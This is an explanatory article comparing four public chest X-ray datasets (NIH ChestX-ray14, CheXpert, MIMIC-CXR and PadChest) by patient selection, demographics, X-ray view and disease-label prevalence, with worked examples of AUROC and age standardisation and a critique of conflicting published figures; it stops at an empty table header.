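# Differences in patients and disease labels across public chest X-ray datasets, and their effect on diagnostic models

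## What are the four datasets, and how did patients come to be in them?

A chest X-ray dataset is a collection of images that a hospital took during routine care and later released, without identifying details, so that researchers could train and test computer models on them. It usually also contains facts about each patient, such as age and sex, and a record of what the radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) saw. That record may be the radiologist's written report or a set of labels drawn from it.

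Four of these datasets underlie most research on AI that reads chest X-rays. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) uses images from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses images from Stanford Hospital in California. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) uses the archive of a Boston hospital, and *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) uses the archive of a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Each team had its own rule for which X-rays to include.

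| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Rule of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 (first ChestX-ray8) | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Frontal X-rays, found by searching reports for disease words |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | X-rays from inpatient and outpatient centres |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | All chest X-rays of anyone who had one in the emergency department |
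| PadChest | Hospital Universitario de San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | about 160,000 | about 67,000 | All chest X-rays that the hospital's radiologists reported |

### Why researchers settled on these four

Before 2017, the largest public chest X-ray dataset that Wang and colleagues knew of was OpenI, from Indiana, with 7,470 images. Crowd workers who label everyday photographs cannot label X-rays, and paying doctors to label a hundred thousand images would be too expensive. Wang and colleagues instead used software to extract disease labels from reports that radiologists had already written. The later datasets use the same approach, although physicians first labelled 27% of PadChest's reports by hand.

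By 2019 the NIH images had become the most common benchmark in the field. Irvin and colleagues objected that its test labels also came from software, so a model could score well by reproducing the software's mistakes. For CheXpert, they therefore had radiologists label 200 X-ray studies for validation and 500 for testing, using the images themselves. A study is one examination, which may include several images but has one report. The MIT group behind MIMIC-CXR worked with Stanford so that researchers could easily use MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together. Alistair Johnson of MIT explained in Health Imaging that a result from one hospital may reflect the patients that hospital sees or the way it treats them.

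A large collection of X-rays can still contain few examples of some conditions. A US cancer screening trial had already produced 185,421 chest X-rays, more than the NIH collection. But Irvin and colleagues noted that, because of how the trial had collected them, few of these images showed an enlarged heart, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air around the lung). Most people who come for screening do not have these conditions.

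### What a model learns from, and how researchers score it

A finding is an abnormality visible on the X-ray, such as pleural effusion. A label is the dataset's record of that finding for a given image or study. In CheXpert, each label is present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Irvin and colleagues give a sample report in which the radiologist wrote that there was no focal consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid or other material), so consolidation is labeled absent. Pneumonia is labeled uncertain because the radiologist described a net-like pattern of fine lines that might be an atypical infection, and fracture is labeled present because of old rib fractures. The radiologist wrote nothing about edema (fluid within the lung), so that label is blank. Because labels record what a radiologist chose to write, a blank label doesn't prove that the lung was clear.

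X-rays also differ in the direction of the beam. For a posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient usually stands in the X-ray department with the chest against the detector, and the beam enters through the back. For an anteroposterior (AP) view, the beam enters through the front. Staff often take AP views with a mobile machine at the bedside because the patient is too ill to stand. PA and AP views are both called frontal views, while a lateral view is taken from the side.

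The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on too few AP images may mistake this for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Posture also changes how fluid around the lung looks. In a standing patient, the fluid sinks and forms a curved upper edge, while in a patient lying down it spreads out and makes one side of the chest look hazier. The share of AP views in a dataset is a rough guide to how sick its patients were.

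A model trained on such data gives each image a score for each finding. To turn scores into answers, someone has to pick a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model calls an image positive. Take 1,000 images, of which 100 show a pleural effusion, and a threshold of 0.5. The counts here are invented:

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0.5 or higher (positive) | 80 | 90 |
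| Score below 0.5 (negative) | 20 | 810 |
| All images | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the model classifies as positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of images without the finding that it classifies as positive, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might raise sensitivity to 90% (90 of the 100 images with an effusion) but also raise the false positive rate to 25% (225 of the 900 images without one).

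Most papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random image with the finding scores above a random image without it. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and the AUROC is the share that the model orders correctly, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value does not guarantee that a threshold of 0.5, or any other, is a sensible choice.

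### NIH: patients in research studies

Two selection steps determined which patients are in the NIH dataset. The first was admission to the NIH Clinical Center, a research-only hospital. Every patient there enters under a research protocol, according to the center's brochure *The Mark O. Hatfield Clinical Research Center*. According to an older recruitment page from the center, *Why Work at the Clinical Center*, the hospital admits only people with the exact kind or stage of illness that its scientists are studying, and it has no maternity service.

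The NIH Clinical Center (2018) counted 1,631 active studies for 2017. These included 791 clinical trials, nearly all early-phase, and 750 natural history studies, which follow the course of a disease. According to NIH's reference page *Clinical Center (CC)*, many of the natural history studies concern rare diseases, and study participants include healthy volunteers. When the hospital released the images, it said many of the patients had advanced lung disease (NIH Clinical Center, 2017).

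One would therefore expect many patients with cancers and unusual diseases, often well enough to travel, who return for repeated follow-up X-rays. Elderly patients with sudden pneumonia, who fill ordinary hospitals in winter, should be few. The figures are consistent with this. In 2017 the hospital had 92,329 outpatient visits and only 4,563 admissions. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis* (Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the images are PA views and that the median age is 49, more than ten years lower than in CheXpert and PadChest. Labels for lung mass and for nodule are each more than four times as common as labels for pneumonia, though the way radiologists word their reports may explain part of the difference.

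The second filter was a word search. Wang and colleagues pulled every report related to eight disease terms from the archive, with its images. The terms were atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), cardiomegaly, effusion, infiltration, mass, nodule, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The search also found reports that ruled out a disease, with phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and a later step had to identify these. In the end, 84,312 of the 108,948 images (77%) were classed as normal. The search would have missed healthy chests whose reports were too short to include any of the eight terms.

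ChestX-ray8 became ChestX-ray14 when the same team added six findings (consolidation, edema, emphysema, fibrosis, pleural thickening and hernia) and mined the reports again. The number of images rose by only 3%, to 112,120, but the number labeled with atelectasis rose from 5,789 to 11,535, effusion from 6,331 to 13,307 and nodule from 1,971 to 6,323, while the number labeled with mass fell slightly. Too few images were added for new patients to explain these increases. The definition of a normal image also changed. In the first version, an image counted as normal if the software found no disease of any kind in the report, or if the report contained a phrase such as "normal size". In the second, the 60,412 images labeled "no finding" have none of the 14 listed findings, but some may well show something else. Results on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Anyone can download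 the images for free.

### MIMIC-CXR: people who came through the emergency department

Johnson and colleagues searched the Boston hospital's records for patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then extracted every chest X-ray those patients had in any department of the hospital during those years.

For example, a man who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department for chest pain in 2012 would contribute that X-ray, a routine one from 2011 and the daily bedside X-rays from a serious illness in 2015. A woman who had planned lung surgery and years of check-ups would contribute nothing if she never had a chest X-ray in the emergency department during the period. The rule should therefore yield a mix of people who went home after a clear X-ray and acutely ill people whom the hospital then X-rayed many more times.

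The types of examination support this. About 66% of the images come from standard examinations with a PA and a lateral view, and 33% from portable AP examinations. Since the first group includes lateral images, AP views must make up more than a third of the frontal images.

Patients are in MIMIC-CXR because they once had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, and most people who have one there never need intensive care. The dataset does include some X-rays from intensive care. When Johnson and colleagues checked images for private details, they found some with "MICU", for medical intensive care unit, printed on them. But MIMIC-CXR can easily be mistaken for the X-ray counterpart of MIMIC-III, an earlier database from the same group that consists of intensive-care records.

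MIMIC-CXR takes more effort to access than the NIH images. Users must obtain credentials, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement not to share the files or try to identify anyone, according to the page for the current version, *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024). The core release consists of images and reports. Labels are in a companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2019), and patients' race is in another file, which Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) used in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*.

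Researchers can also link the X-rays to MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records from the same centre, to find out what else happened to a patient. MIT's documentation lists 64,588 patients for the same 227,835 studies, about 800 fewer than in the paper.

### PadChest and CheXpert: the archive of a whole hospital

PadChest has the simplest inclusion rule. Bustos and colleagues took all available chest X-rays that 18 radiologists at the Alicante hospital had read and reported from January 2009 to December 2017. They left out unreadable files, oblique and other unusual views, and X-rays without a usable report, including some with no report at all. The paper gives two image totals, 160,868 and 168,861.

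PadChest patients were not selected by disease or department, so the dataset covers the full range of a general hospital's work. It includes many patients who could walk to the X-ray room, which fits Lotfinia and colleagues' finding that 83% of its frontal images are PA views. It also includes small children, whose X-rays Bustos and colleagues put in a separate category. The regional medical image bank of Valencia distributes the data. A later release, PadChest-GR, links sentences in the reports to the parts of the image they describe.

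Irvin and colleagues collected CheXpert's X-rays from Stanford's inpatient and outpatient centres between October 2002 and July 2017, and they mention no search for diseases. The patient mix is very different from PadChest's, although the two datasets are described in similar ways. Of the frontal images that Lotfinia and colleagues used, 84% are AP views, almost the reverse of PadChest. Irvin and colleagues also report that 56% of studies show support devices such as tubes, lines or pacemakers, and only 9% have no finding at all. Most of these X-rays must come from people who were lying in a hospital bed. This has to be inferred from the images, because the published selection rule is vague and Irvin and colleagues do not give the split between inpatients and outpatients.

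Stanford's imaging centre, AIMI, offers its datasets free for non-commercial research, under the terms in *AIMI Shared Datasets*. After the original CheXpert dataset, it released *CheXpert Plus*, which pairs 223,462 images with their radiology reports, and *CheXpert Demo Data*, which adds patients' self-reported race.

### Patients who come back

All four teams collected X-rays, so patients who had more X-rays make up more of each dataset. PadChest has about 1.6 studies per patient, CheXpert Plus 2.9 and MIMIC-CXR 3.5. The NIH set has about 3.6 frontal images per patient. A few very sick people can pull these averages up. Someone X-rayed daily during two weeks in intensive care adds fourteen images, quite possibly all showing the same effusion and tubes. The share of images with a finding can therefore be well above the share of patients who ever had it.

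## How do age, sex, race and X-ray view differ between the datasets?

Averaged across images, patient age is 47 in the NIH dataset, 58.5 in PadChest and, according to Meissen and colleagues, 60 in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The table below compares the four datasets by age, sex, race, insurance and X-ray view. Its percentages are shares of images, not patients, because models learn from images.

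These figures come from several papers because no single paper gives them all. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) counts the images in each age and sex group for NIH and CheXpert. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) does the same for MIMIC-CXR and also counts race in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The insurance figures come from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), and the shares of AP views come from *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026). For PadChest, Bustos and colleagues give age and sex, and *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari,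 2026) gives the share of frontal images from people aged 60 or over. A dash means none of these papers gives the figure.

| Share of images | NIH | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean age | 47 | 60 | 60 | 58.5 (median 62) |
| Under 18 | 4.7% (5,241 images) | 3 images | none counted | – |
| 18–39 | 27% | 14% | 15% | – |
| 40–59 | 44% | 31% | 32% | – |
| 60–79 | 23% | 39% | 39% | – |
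| 80 or over | 1% | 16% | 13% | – |
| All aged 60 or over | 24% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| Female | 43.5% | 40.6% | 47.8% | about 50% |
| AP views, of frontal images | 40% | 84% | 58% | 17% |
| Race | not released | White 56%, Black 5%, other or unknown 38% | White 61%, Black 16%, other or unknown 24% | not released |
| Insurance, where known | not released | not in the original release | Medicare 46%, Medicaid 9%, other 45% | not released |

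### Age

NIH is the outlier in age. Its images come from a hospital that admits patients for research, and only 1,135 of them are of people aged 80 or over, compared with 35,766 in CheXpert. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have almost the same age profile, and no age band differs by more than three percentage points.

The PadChest figure of 53% is somewhat uncertain, because Solomon and colleagues also report 33% for CheXpert, while Badawy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both find 55%. But PadChest's median age of 62 independently implies that more than half of its images come from people over 60.

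ChestX-ray14 includes children, although several papers describe it as a dataset of adults. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues list it as an adult cohort in the same table that gives its youngest patient's age as one year. They also list PadChest as adult, although its youngest patients were infants. Yayan (2026), in *Sex-, Age-, and Projection-Related Variability in Pneumothorax and Pulmonary Mass Detection Frequencies*, calls all 30,805 ChestX-ray14 patients adults and says the analysis excluded anyone under 18. But the paper reports analysing all 112,120 images, and excluding the children would leave only 106,879.

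The common age band of 0 to 20, used by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, is misleading because results for it concern mostly children in NIH and young adults in CheXpert. The band holds about 6,800 images in NIH, and roughly three quarters of them show children. It holds about 1,900 in CheXpert, and all but three show people aged 18 or older.

The ages in MIMIC-CXR come from the linked hospital records in MIMIC-IV and are not exact for the oldest patients. *Medical transformer for multimodal survival prediction in intensive care* explains that the providers of MIMIC-IV gave everyone older than 89 the age of 91 to protect anonymity. The highest age that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found in CheXpert is 90, which may reflect a similar ceiling.

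The date used to calculate a patient's age matters more. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that 41% of MIMIC-CXR's images fall in the age bands above 60, while Zhang and colleagues report 53%. Their figures for CheXpert differ by less than a percentage point, so different age bands can't explain the gap. The likely cause is that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the patient's age at first admission. Someone first admitted at 58 may have had most of their X-rays at 62 or 63. The 53% presumably reflects age at the time of the X-ray, which is more useful for a model that learns from the images.

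### Counting patients instead of images

Published figures for sex in MIMIC-CXR look contradictory: some papers give 47.8% female and others 52.2%. Both are correct. The first is the share of images, as counted by Zhang and colleagues and by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. The second is the share of patients. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, counted both ways for 230,697 frontal images from 60,518 people:

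| MIMIC-CXR, frontal images only | Counting patients | Counting images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 52.2% | 46.2% |
| Mean age | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Heart failure | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| Acute kidney injury | 22.8% | 42.9% |
| Respiratory failure | 7.1% | 16.9% |

Most patients in the dataset are women, but most of the images are of men, because the average man has 4.3 frontal images and the average woman 3.4. Men account for 52.2% of all images, frontal and lateral combined.

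Counting images instead of patients changes the proportion with an illness much more than it changes the proportion of each sex. Patients diagnosed with heart failure have an average of 7.3 frontal images each, and everyone else has 3.1. Kim and colleagues counted a patient as having an illness if any of their hospital admissions carried the code for it, so some of the X-rays date from before the diagnosis. Even so, heart failure patients make up about twice as large a share of the images used to train a model on this dataset as they do of the patients.

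Only 7% of patients in the Boston cohort were ever diagnosed with respiratory failure. Kim and colleagues' description of the cohort as heavy in intensive-care patients therefore fits the patients poorly, though it may be reasonable for the images.

Bustos and colleagues report conflicting counts of PadChest images by sex. In the text, they give 80,923 images for women and 79,923 for men, but their table reverses the numbers. The split is nearly even either way, since the counts differ by only 1,000 out of about 160,000 images.

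According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, patients reported their own sex in MIMIC-CXR and NIH, but clinicians assigned it in CheXpert.

### Race and insurance

Most images in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR show White patients, but the published share runs from 56% to 78%. Nearly all of that range comes from the choice of whom to include:

| White share of images | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- |
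| Everyone, with unknown race counted under "other" (Zhang and colleagues) | 56% | 61% |
| Everyone whose race is known (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues) | – | 68% |
| White, Asian and Black patients only (Glocker and colleagues) | 78% | 77% |

The last row is from *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). If White patients account for 56% of all CheXpert images and 78% of the images from the three groups, then the three groups account for about 72% of the dataset. The remaining 28% of images show people of another race or of unknown race. The same calculation for MIMIC-CXR puts about 22% of images outside the three groups. Counting patients instead of images makes little difference here. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, for example, Black people make up 20% of patients and appear in 19% of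 images.

Some differences between the hospitals hold under all of these counts. The share of images from Black patients is roughly three times as large in Boston as at Stanford. Asian patients, whom Zhang and colleagues place under "other", account for 15% of the three-group images at Stanford and 4% in Boston.

In MIMIC-CXR, race is not missing at random. The X-ray files don't include race or insurance, so researchers have to obtain MIMIC-IV, which has its own access procedure, and match the patient numbers. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) lists the fields available from the hospital's records: age, sex, self-reported race and ethnicity, marital status, insurance and mortality. Race comes from the table of hospital admissions and can differ between a patient's admissions, so Kim and colleagues used the known category that appeared most often.

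A patient who had an X-ray in the emergency department and went home may have no admission record to match to the X-ray. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found about 100,000 X-rays without race or insurance data and attributed them to such patients. They wrote that the hospital collected this information only for patients who entered intensive care, which seems too narrow because race is recorded for hospital admissions in general. The number of X-rays missing race may also have fallen since then, as Zhang and colleagues' entire "other" group, which includes unknown race, has about 89,000 images.

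We would expect people who went home to be healthier, and the labels are consistent with this. In Zhang and colleagues' full count, 50% of images in the "other" group have no finding, compared with 35% of images from White patients. When they kept only X-rays taken during a hospital stay, the "other" group fell from 24% to 18% of images, and the shares with no finding were nearly equal, at 30% and 29%. Most of the extra clear X-rays in the "other" group must therefore come from people who were not staying in the hospital.

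Excluding patients of unknown race also excludes many of the younger and healthier patients. The mean age in Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample is 65, about five years above the mean for the full dataset. Solomon and colleagues removed images with unknown race or insurance, among other exclusions, which raised the share of images from people aged 60 or over from 53% to 59%.

Age and sex are available for MIMIC-CXR through its link to MIMIC-IV, although Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues mark them as not available. Stanford has released self-reported race for CheXpert, and Zhang and colleagues and Glocker and colleagues used it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues wrote in 2021, before that release, that CheXpert reports only age and sex.

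NIH and PadChest still have no race field. PadChest's published fields include the patient's sex and year of birth, but not race or insurance. The NIH hospital treats its patients free of charge, so an insurance field would reveal little about their care there. In MIMIC-CXR, insurance is a rough stand-in for income, because Medicaid is the US public programme for people with low incomes. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left the Medicare group out of their comparison of error rates because it is so closely tied to age.

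Most public chest X-ray datasets leave out race. *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 public datasets that were available on 1 February 2021. Nineteen reported age and 18 reported sex, but only two reported race or ethnicity and only one reported insurance. Seventeen gave demographic data for each image, which is needed to compare a model's errors between groups. The 13 datasets with a usable breakdown by sex averaged 55% male, ranging from 48% to 70%. CheXpert later released data on race, which is an improvement but does not fill the gap in most of the other datasets.

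### View

The datasets differ more in their share of AP views than in patient age. CheXpert and PadChest patients are of similar age, but AP views dominate CheXpert and are uncommon in PadChest. MIMIC-CXR falls between them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report 58% AP views in their selection of its frontal images, and Kim and colleagues report 60.5% in a slightly different selection.

Bustos and colleagues also recorded posture in PadChest. The patient was lying down in 14,355 of the 19,513 AP images and upright in the other 5,158. The files for another 20,367 images did not state the view, so the team used a model to sort them into PA and lateral. Any AP images among these would have been mislabeled, so the true AP share may be a little above 17%.

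Sicker patients have more AP views, so selecting images by view also affects which patients are included. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on software that edits X-rays, used only the PA images of adults in CheXpert, which left 29,453 images, about 15% of the frontal ones. The mean patient age was 57 and 38% of the images were of women, compared with 60 and 41% in the full dataset.

For MIMIC-CXR, the same paper describes selecting frontal images from adults, but its set contains only 94,067 of the dataset's more than 240,000 frontal images. That count is close to what one would expect for PA views alone, so the selection probably used criteria that the paper doesn't describe. The selected images are 53% female with a mean age of 56, whereas Kim and colleagues' frontal images are 46% female with a mean age of 61. Papers that report results on MIMIC-CXR can therefore have tested their models on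 quite different groups of patients.

The patients who get AP views also differ between hospitals. In CheXpert, the PA images come from people younger than average, so the AP images must come from older people. In NIH, Yayan found that the odds of an AP view instead fell with age, by 0.4% per year or about 11% over 30 years, and were 15% higher for men. These effects are small, but they mean a model can't use the AP view as a sign of old age in NIH as it could in CheXpert.

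### Groups that overlap

Age, sex and race are also entangled with one another. Glocker and colleagues broke down CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR by race:

| | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert: mean age | 64 | 61 | 56 |
| CheXpert: female | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MIMIC-CXR: mean age | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| MIMIC-CXR: female | 43% | 44% | 60% |

Black patients are the youngest racial group in both datasets and the one with the highest proportion of women. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, they account for 24% of the images of women and 14% of the images of men. Comparing a model's errors on Black and White patients in that sample therefore also means comparing a mostly female group with a mostly male group that is five years older.

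The balance of women and men also varies with age. Women account for 41% of all CheXpert images but 48% of those from people aged 80 or over, according to Badawy and colleagues' counts. In PadChest, where the overall split is even, more of the images come from women between the ages of 43 and 60, and more come from men between 71 and 75.

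## Why is the same finding far more common in one dataset than in another?

In CheXpert, 40% of images are labeled with pleural effusion, compared with 12% of images in the NIH dataset and 8% of studies in PadChest. This share is called the label's prevalence, and it varies by a similar amount for most findings.

The table below combines counts from several papers. Badawy and colleagues counted five findings in NIH and CheXpert, and Zhang and colleagues counted pneumothorax and "No Finding" in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The other MIMIC-CXR figures and the CheXpert pneumonia figure come from *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* (Kuo, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) and cover only frontal images. The PadChest percentages are the study counts published by Bustos and colleagues, divided by the dataset's 109,931 studies. A dash marks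 a missing count.

| Label | NIH | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleural effusion | 11.9% | 40.0% | 23.7% | 7.8% |
| Edema | 2.1% | 23.8% | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| Atelectasis | 10.3% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.5% | 11.9% | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Consolidation | 4.2% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Pneumonia | – | 2.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Pneumothorax | – | 8.7% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
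| "No Finding" ("normal" in PadChest) | 53.9% | 10.0% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

In the NIH dataset, 60,412 of 112,120 images (53.9%) are labeled "No Finding". Solomon and colleagues give 42.7%, but this appears to be a percentage of all labels, and one image can have several labels.

Effusion and edema are by far the most common in CheXpert, which fits its many bedside X-rays. But cardiomegaly is more common in MIMIC-CXR, and pneumonia is three times as common there, so sicker patients in CheXpert would not by themselves explain the differences between the datasets.

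### Age and sex

Chest X-rays of older people are more often abnormal. In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from people aged 18 to 39 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 23% of images from people aged 80 or over. A dataset from a hospital with older patients should therefore show more disease than one from a hospital with younger patients, even if people of the same age are equally sick at both.

Age can't explain the difference between CheXpert and PadChest, since their patients are about equally old and effusion is five times as common in CheXpert. For other pairs of datasets, direct standardisation gives an estimate of how much age explains. It recomputes one dataset's prevalence as if it had the age mix of the other:

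standardised prevalence = Σ (wₛ × pₛ)

Suppose we want to give MIMIC-CXR the age mix of CheXpert. Then s is an age band, pₛ is the prevalence in that band in MIMIC-CXR, wₛ is the band's share of CheXpert's images, and Σ means adding up the products over all bands. Zhang and colleagues' counts are enough to do this for "No Finding":

| Age | Share of CheXpert images (wₛ) | "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR (pₛ) | Product | "No Finding" in CheXpert |
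| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 13.88% | 63.41% | 8.80% | 20.49% |
| 40–59 | 31.07% | 45.51% | 14.14% | 12.40% |
| 60–79 | 39.01% | 31.91% | 12.45% | 7.00% |
| 80 or over | 16.05% | 22.86% | 3.67% | 3.70% |
| All | 100% | 39.73% | 39.06% | 10.02% |

Adjusting MIMIC-CXR to match CheXpert's age mix lowers its "No Finding" rate only from 39.7% to 39.1%, so age explains about 2% of the 30-point gap between the two datasets. Matching the sex ratio instead lowers the rate to 39.3%. The gap is large within every age band. An image of someone aged 80 or over in MIMIC-CXR is more likely to be labeled "No Finding" than an image of someone under 40 in CheXpert.

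Age also explains less than a tenth of the gap in "No Finding" rates between CheXpert and NIH, even though NIH's patients are much younger. The rate is 10.0% in CheXpert and 53.9% in NIH. Giving CheXpert the age mix of NIH's adults raises its rate to only 13.3%.

Badawy and colleagues reported a larger effect for individual findings. Using the spreadsheets that come with NIH and CheXpert, they divided the images into ten groups by age and sex, then reweighted the CheXpert groups to match the NIH mix. They counted uncertain labels in CheXpert as negative. They concluded that age and sex explain about 25% to 40% of the differences in prevalence, measured as the fraction of the original gap that the reweighting removed.

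However, the paper contains two conflicting sets of standardised figures, one in the table that supports this conclusion and the other in a table of confidence intervals. The shares below are recalculated from the rounded prevalences, so they can differ slightly from the published ones.

| Finding | NIH | CheXpert | CheXpert standardised, main table | Share of gap explained | CheXpert standardised, table of intervals | Share of gap explained |
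| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidation | 4.16% | 6.12% | 5.66% | 23% | 5.69% | 22% |
| Atelectasis | 10.31% | 15.16% | 13.21% | 40% | 15.52% | −7% |
| Pleural effusion | 11.88% | 39.98% | 31.07% | 32% | 39.18% | 3% |
| Edema | 2.05% | 23.75% | 16.91% | 32% | 23.05% | 3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.48% | 11.93% | 9.08% | 30% | 11.09% | 9% |

The disagreement is too large to be due to chance, since the interval for the standardised prevalence of effusion runs from 39.04% to 39.32%, well above 31.07%. Badawy and colleagues also write that standardisation lowered the prevalence of every finding, but in the table of intervals the prevalence of atelectasis rises.

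People aged 60 or over account for 55% of the images in CheXpert and 24% in NIH. By a rough calculation, this difference would lower the prevalence of effusion from 40% to 31% only if about 53% of CheXpert's images of people aged 60 or over showed an effusion, compared with 24% of its images of younger people. It would lower the prevalence only to 39.2% if those shares were about 41% and 39%.

The larger contrast looks doubtful because, by Zhang and colleagues' counts, the share of CheXpert images with any finding rises only from 85% below age 60 to 94% above it. This evidence is not conclusive, since a single image can show several findings. Anyone with the CheXpert spreadsheet could check by counting effusions by age.

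Children are another problem for this comparison. They appear in 4.7% of NIH's images, but CheXpert has only three images of children, all of girls. It therefore provides no prevalence for boys, and its prevalence for girls is nearly meaningless. Badawy and colleagues write that empty groups "contribute no information", but they don't describe rescaling the weights of the other groups. If the calculation in effect counted both groups of children as having no disease, that alone would lower the standardised prevalence of effusion by about 1.5 percentage points. For consolidation, it could account for more than half of the reduction they attribute to age and sex.

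The range of 25% to 40% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. Even if it is right, CheXpert still has 19 percentage points more effusion than NIH after the adjustment. The adjustment may also remove some differences that age itself doesn't cause. Older patients at Stanford are more likely to have had a bedside X-ray, so giving more weight to younger patients also gives more weight to healthier ones.

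Some findings are more common in younger patients. In CheXpert, 12.5% of images from people aged 18 to 39 show a pneumothorax, compared with 5.0% from people aged 80 or over, perhaps because more of the younger patients had injuries or chest surgery. If CheXpert had the same age mix as NIH's adults, its prevalence of pneumothorax would rise from 8.7% to 9.8%.

### Clinical setting

Hospitalized patients are more likely to have an effusion than outpatients of the same age, and the four datasets include these two groups in very different proportions.

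In MIMIC-CXR, whose images all come from one hospital, the share labeled "No Finding" depends on which patients are included. Zhang and colleagues selected 42,877 images taken during a patient's hospital stay, and 30.1% of them had this label, compared with 39.7% of all images in the dataset. The selected patients were somewhat older, but adjusting the whole dataset to match their age mix lowers its rate only to 38.2%. The remaining gap of about eight percentage points comes from something other than age, most likely how ill these patients were.

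This also means that hospital stays can't explain the whole gap with CheXpert. Only 10% of CheXpert's images have the "No Finding" label, even though the dataset includes outpatients. CheXpert may still have more intensive care patients than MIMIC-CXR. According to Kuo and colleagues, the labeler found support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, in 56% of CheXpert's frontal images and 30% of MIMIC-CXR's.

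People who get a lateral view can usually stand, so lateral images allow a comparison of healthier patients. Combining Kuo and colleagues' counts of frontal images with Zhang and colleagues' counts of all images gives an approximate "No Finding" rate for each view. The rate is about a third for frontal images and half for lateral ones in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 9% and about 17% in CheXpert. Even among patients well enough for a lateral view, the gap between the hospitals is therefore over 30 percentage points.

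Part of the gap may come from real differences between the patients. Outpatients at Stanford may have more chronic heart and lung disease than people who come to an emergency department in Boston with a cough. But the gap is also a reason to suspect that the label means different things in the two datasets.

The reason for an X-ray can also affect which findings the radiologist mentions. Doctors in emergency departments often order X-rays to check for infection. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces two MIMIC-CXR reports that list possible pneumonia or infection as the reason for the X-ray. Frequent requests to check for pneumonia may help explain why the pneumonia label is three times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert.

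The low figures for NIH and PadChest also fit the way these hospitals work. The NIH hospital admits people to planned studies, so it is unlikely to see someone with sudden heart failure, a common cause of edema. PadChest includes only X-rays with a radiologist's report. Bustos and colleagues point out that X-rays ordered to answer a yes-or-no question don't always get a report, and they believe this may have contributed to the differences in prevalence between datasets. One such question would be whether a tube is in the right position, and patients who need that check tend to be very ill.

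### How each dataset turns reports into labels

All four datasets take their labels from radiologists' reports, but each team used a different method or a different part of the report. Many reports have a detailed description of the image, often headed "findings", and a short summary headed "impression".

| | NIH | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
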